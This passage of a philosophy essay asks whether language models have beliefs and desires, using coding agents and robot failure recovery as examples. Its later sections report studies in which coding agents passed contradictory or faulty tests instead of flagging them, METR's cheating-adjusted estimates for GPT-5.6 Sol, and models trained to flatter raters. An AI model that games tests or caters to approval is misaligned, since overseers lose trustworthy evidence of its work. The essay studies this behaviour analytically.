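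It is also hard to measure how strongly a model believes something. A model divides its probability for the next piece of text among "324", "about", "over" and every other possible continuation, so the probability it gives to "324" isn't its confidence that the tower is 324 metres tall. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street consider this gap between words and propositions an intractable problem for measuring a model's degrees of belief.

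Cappelen and Dever, in a 2025 paper, begin with the evidence that people who use language models reliably find that the models literally answer questions. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so this is also evidence that models have both. The argument moves too fast, because travellers also say that a timetable computer answers their questions, and, as Davidson argued, it can do so without any idea of what a flight is. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a language model can explain what a flight is. That is a better reason to attribute beliefs to it, but it depends on the range of things the model can do, not on our habit of calling its output answers.

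### Mistakes, lies and testimony

The sentence about the Eiffel Tower misleads a reader on all of these views, but the views differ on what went wrong. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence is not even false, and the only mistake is the reader's. If the model is like a library, the sentence is false in the way that an out-of-date guidebook is, but the model itself is not mistaken. If one of the model's internal states has the function of tracking the tower's height, the model has misrepresented the tower. The model can be mistaken in the way the reader is only if it has beliefs.

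A liar says something she believes to be false, usually so that someone else will believe it. A system without beliefs and intentions can't lie, however many false sentences it produces. Cooney trained models to state the opposite of a hidden "belief". Whether those models lied depends on whether what was hidden was a belief. A detector for such cases would be useful either way, because the output was false and something in the model carried that information.

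Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if models assert nothing, people who learn from them are not learning from testimony, and they leave open how such people come to know anything. They may learn from a model as they do from a thermometer. Someone who reads a thermometer has only the evidence that it is usually right, whereas someone whose friend tells her the height of the tower can rely partly on the friend's having vouched for it, and can complain if the friend was careless. A model's user may also have excellent evidence that it is usually right, but she needs that evidence for the subject she is asking about, and a confident tone adds nothing to it. If the library view is right, people did vouch for the claims in the training text, but she usually can't find out who they were.

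### Could a model's desires matter?

Some theories hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Levinstein mention this as a reason to care whether models have desires, because others might be able to harm something that has them. They add that harm may also require something more, such as consciousness.

Interpretationism sets a low bar for having desires. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, having desires requires neither consciousness nor intelligence, and that on many views spiders and fish have desires too. On Dennett's generous version, even a thermostat wants the room to be warm. If welfare were only getting what one wants, turning up the boiler would benefit the thermostat. Hardly anyone will accept that, so someone who combines interpretationism with this theory of welfare has to say what else a desire needs before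 satisfying it contributes to welfare.

Butlin sets a higher standard in later work that Millière and Buckner describe. He thinks a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps, and many systems built on language models arguably can. To have desires, it must also have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Most systems built on language models get their goals from their designers, so by this standard they don't have desires in the full sense.

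What a model's states are about also matters because a desire is satisfied only if the thing desired comes about. Suppose a user writes that her mother is ill in Paris, and the model wants the mother to get better. If its states can be about people in Paris, only the mother's recovery will satisfy that desire. If they can be about only text, the closest it could come is wanting the conversation to include the words "she has recovered", and the user could satisfy that desire by typing them while her mother was still ill.

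## Coding agents and robots: when the world makes an action fail

In the 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland gave riding a bicycle, knitting, and eating with a knife and fork as examples of know-how. Such skills have to fit the world as it is here and now. He said that the idea of improving them would make no sense "if the world didn't render a verdict in the form of success or failure". A wish about a conversation is different because a user can satisfy it by typing the right words.

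Haugeland had argued in "Mind Embodied and Embedded" (1995) that philosophers should not study the mind apart from the body and its surroundings. He thought that Davidson and Rorty had given up Descartes's separate mind but kept his view that people are essentially thinkers. He made a similar complaint about early artificial intelligence programs, which stored facts and reasoned about them. To translate "The box was in the pen", such a program had to work out that size mattered and that a box wouldn't fit in a fountain pen. Haugeland thought the programmers' neglect of perception and skilled action was more telling than this difficulty. Twenty years after the interview, language models handle the sentence easily, but robots still have trouble picking up a pen.

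### Losing balance and being mistaken

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, describe a girl learning to ride a bicycle. She already knows that people ride bicycles, but at first she can't balance unless an adult runs beside her. Once she has the skill, the pedals and handlebars provide possibilities for action, which Kiverstein and Rietveld call affordances. If she leans too far, she senses it and corrects herself without thinking. They call a creature's selective responsiveness to affordances skilled intentionality. Even ticks have it. A tick hangs from a branch until it detects an acid found on the skin of mammals, then drops.

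On their view, skilled action can go well or badly without being true or false. The girl can have a better or worse grip on her situation, and she can feel the difference. They think questions of truth arise only in some human activities, such as science and law.

This distinction seems right. If the girl rides into a hedge, her riding has failed, but she hasn't said or thought anything false. If she also believed that her brakes worked, the crash may be evidence against that belief, but she may have forgotten to squeeze the lever. When an action fails, she learns that something went wrong but still has to find out what.

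### When does a system revise its beliefs?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compared a man called Bob with BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob can check this by looking at a map, asking someone who knows, or arguing it out with his friends, but BOT can't. Shanahan held that a person or program can have beliefs about the shared world only if they can update their beliefs appropriately on evidence from that world. Bob doesn't have to check this particular belief, but he must have the general ability.

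Shanahan distinguished the model, which only predicts text, from the larger system that contains it. He allowed that a system might come closer to having beliefs if it regularly consulted a reliable source and corrected its model to match. He was more doubtful about systems that describe pictures, because most at the time relied on fixed correlations and might produce "dog" because the picture contained a kennel. He also discussed SayCan, a robot that could clear up a spill. Its language model proposed steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which were feasible. He still advised caution, because the robot used language in so few ways.

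Many language models now work inside systems that run code. In an example from Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a model writes a function, runs it, reads the error message, and revises the function. Reynolds says that a system has "corrective control" over some matter if it meets five conditions:

1. Changes in the matter reach the system.
2. The system can register a discrepancy.
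3. The check doesn't simply repeat the original error.
4. The discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response.
5. The system can make a change for the better in time.

Like Shanahan, he applies this to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and people. In his example, a separate monitor correctly reports when a thermometer has drifted. If everyone ignores the alerts, the arrangement fails the fifth condition.

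A coding agent can meet all five conditions for the code it runs, so Shanahan's requirement, as he stated it, no longer excludes such systems. But running a function doesn't help an agent find out whether someone in Paris is ill. Reynolds adds that in a chat without memory, a correction lasts only until the conversation ends, because the model's weights don't change. Saved notes can make it last longer. Losing a correction later doesn't mean the system never made the revision, just as a person who forgets a correction overnight still revised her belief when she heard it.

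Shanahan's second reason for caution was that when a person looks up Burundi, the change in her reflects her nature as a language-using animal who shares a world with others. That may matter, but it is a further condition, and anyone who relies on it has to explain why revising beliefs on evidence isn't enough.

### What robots do after they fail

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *Recova* (2026) explains that their training data consists mostly of successful attempts from standard starting positions. A robot that has knocked something over is therefore, like the taxi network after a detour, in a situation that its training rarely covered. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reported that most of these systems could not detect a failure, and that developers usually treated a failure as the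 end of the attempt.

High scores can hide this weakness. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) points out that the best models succeed almost every time on a standard set of tasks, but they start each task from a position chosen in advance. To test recovery, the paper uses real failures to build more than 2,000 scenarios. In some, the robot only needs to try again, while in others it must first put its surroundings back in order.

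*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four models recovered from a failure without help. The best, π0.5, recovered 31 per cent of the time, and the worst, SmolVLA, 3 per cent. ACT recovered in 2 of 31 opportunities. In the task of packing several objects, it recovered in none of its 17 opportunities, and the researchers recorded it repeating itself in 18 attempts. ACT's failures in the world rarely led it to act any better.

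*FailSafe* (2025) describes a system that does respond to failures. Its developers generated failures in a simulator, paired each one with movements that would put it right, and trained a second model on these pairs to watch the robot and correct it during the task. With this model's help, three robot models improved their performance on a set of simulated tasks by as much as 22.6 per cent on average. In *Recova*, a language-model agent monitors the robot, chooses a way to recover, and checks that the scene is workable before the robot resumes. If no known method suits the failure, a person demonstrates one, and the robot can learn from it for future attempts.

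A robot that notices its gripper is empty and looks for the pen behaves rather like the dog that searched for its ball. This meets Shanahan's condition in a small way, since the pen's position affects what the robot does next. But the robot has very few other ways to find out about pens, so there is little reason to attribute more than the simplest beliefs to it.

### Text, approval and automatic checks

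A failure can also change a model during training, but only if the training signal registers it. Suppose developers want a model to say correctly whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91, but it looks prime and many people think it is. If the model learns only by predicting text, its answer will depend on what people have written about 91.

Developers can instead train it on human approval. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes the usual method. Raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to maximise the predicted reward. Developers commonly give each response a score r and fit the scores so that

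P(a rater prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(*b*) − r(*a*))].

If 70 per cent of raters prefer "91 is prime", the wrong answer will score 0.85 higher than the right one, even though 91 is 7 × 13, because the formula does not depend on which answer is correct.

Shanahan described a model trained this way as still predicting likely words, but now ones that raters would approve of. Reynolds adds that what raters approve of is also a fact about the world. A model that flatters its users may track this fact very accurately, but it is the wrong fact to track. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) views approval more favourably, arguing that human feedback determines what is correct for a chatbot and that a consensus theory of truth suits such systems best. But if all the raters thought 91 was prime, they and the chatbot would be wrong, just as Haugeland's villagers were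 about swallows. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the more modest point that human feedback can reward truthfulness, which it can if the raters check the answers.

An automatic check does the division every time. A program can divide 91 by 7 and mark the wrong answer wrong, whatever anyone thinks. Checking a whole program is harder, because a set of tests covers only some cases. Suppose a model writes a program that counts every odd number above 1 as prime. Of the 99 numbers from 2 to 100, it gets 26 wrong: 25 odd numbers that aren't prime, and 2, which is. The chance that it passes ten tests on numbers chosen at random is

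(73/99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A formal proof can cover all numbers, but it shows only that the program matches a stated definition. If the definition of "prime" doesn't exclude 1, a program that counts 1 as prime can still be proved to match it.

Automatic checks are the strictest of these signals where someone can write a good one. Reynolds notes that they can give developers corrective control over a model's outputs during training, but the model no longer has the checker when training ends. The calculation for ten tests also assumes that the program and the tests were chosen independently. If an agent can read the tests and revise its program until it passes, ten passes may provide little more evidence than one, as with witnesses who have talked to one another.

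### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. In one, the agent had to write a program that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, the multiples of 3 that qualify are 12 and 18, so the answer is 2. The researchers changed the test to expect 3. In another version of each task, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it.

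In the main experiments, the researchers told the agents to follow the description and, if they found a flawed test, to stop and explain what was wrong with it. Every pass counted as cheating, so the ideal score was zero. The researchers built 349 tasks from repairs to real software projects and 103 from shorter programming problems. For the software projects, they checked that both the correct repair and the unchanged software failed the altered tests.

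GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks with one changed answer and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 passed 49 per cent. The models passed far fewer of the shorter problems, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of those with one changed answer. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

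On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent under the loosest instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest. The loosest instructions told agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that chose the tests was not clearly disobeying. This doesn't explain the 54 per cent rate on the repair tasks, because those agents had the strict instructions.

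Feedback from failed tests helped agents both solve real problems and pass faulty tests. When they could submit several attempts, their average success on the unaltered repair tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, and their average cheating rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33 to 38 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by flagging it for a person to look at. GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory repair tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Performance on the unaltered tasks dropped only a little, so GPT-5 can't have been flagging everything and must have been able to distinguish many of the contradictory tasks from sound ones. That ability is close to what Haugeland called a constitutive skill. But when GPT-5 had no easy way to report the conflict, it often went on to pass the tests.

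### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three used the same attempts and differed only in how METR scored those it classed as cheating, where the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out.

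| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR usually scores cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so how a few attempts are scored can also change the estimates a great deal.

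The highest figure reflects the model's ability to pass by any means, which is not what METR designed the tasks to measure. But the lowest figure may underestimate its skill, since the model might have been able to do the tasks it cheated on properly. METR judged from other evidence, including scores OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

### Serving the measure and holding to the task

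In all these cases, something outside the agent constrains it. A test passes or fails regardless of what the model predicts, and the agent changes its program in response. But when the test and the task conflict, an agent that follows the test responds to the checker's result rather than to what the researchers built the checker to measure, much as Dennett's vending machine accepts any slug that passes its coin test.

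People also satisfy measures without doing what the measures were meant to encourage. If parents praise a girl learning to ride a bicycle for every day without a fall, she can earn the praise by keeping one foot on the ground. She may still know what riding is and be able to care about it. Likewise, an agent's success on a faulty test doesn't prove that it is incapable of sticking to a task. Zhong and colleagues tested no human programmers, so their results can't show whether people would do better in the same position.

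The girl's parents will probably notice her foot, however, and she may get bored and start to ride. An agent's users also have to notice when it cheats. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating, and the models detected 86 to 89 per cent of it on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the repair tasks.

A low cheating rate doesn't show that an agent is trying to do the task rather than just pass the tests either, because it may have tried to pass and failed. It would be better evidence if the agent left a faulty test failing and reported the fault, even though this lowered its score and nobody had reminded it to look for faults. It must also fix its own program when the test is right. An agent that always blamed the test would be like the astrologer who explains away every contract that goes well. Researchers could mix sound tests, faulty tests and faulty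 descriptions, and see whether the agent corrects whichever of the program, test or description is wrong.

If developers then trained agents on such a mixture, reporting a fault would also earn a reward, and agents could learn to report faults just to get it. Researchers would therefore have to test agents with kinds of conflict that they had not met in training. For example, a robot's camera might show a pen in its gripper while its weight sensor registers nothing. A robot that relied on the camera alone would carry on to the next step, while one still trying to move the pen would open the gripper, look from another angle, and search the table if the pen wasn't there.
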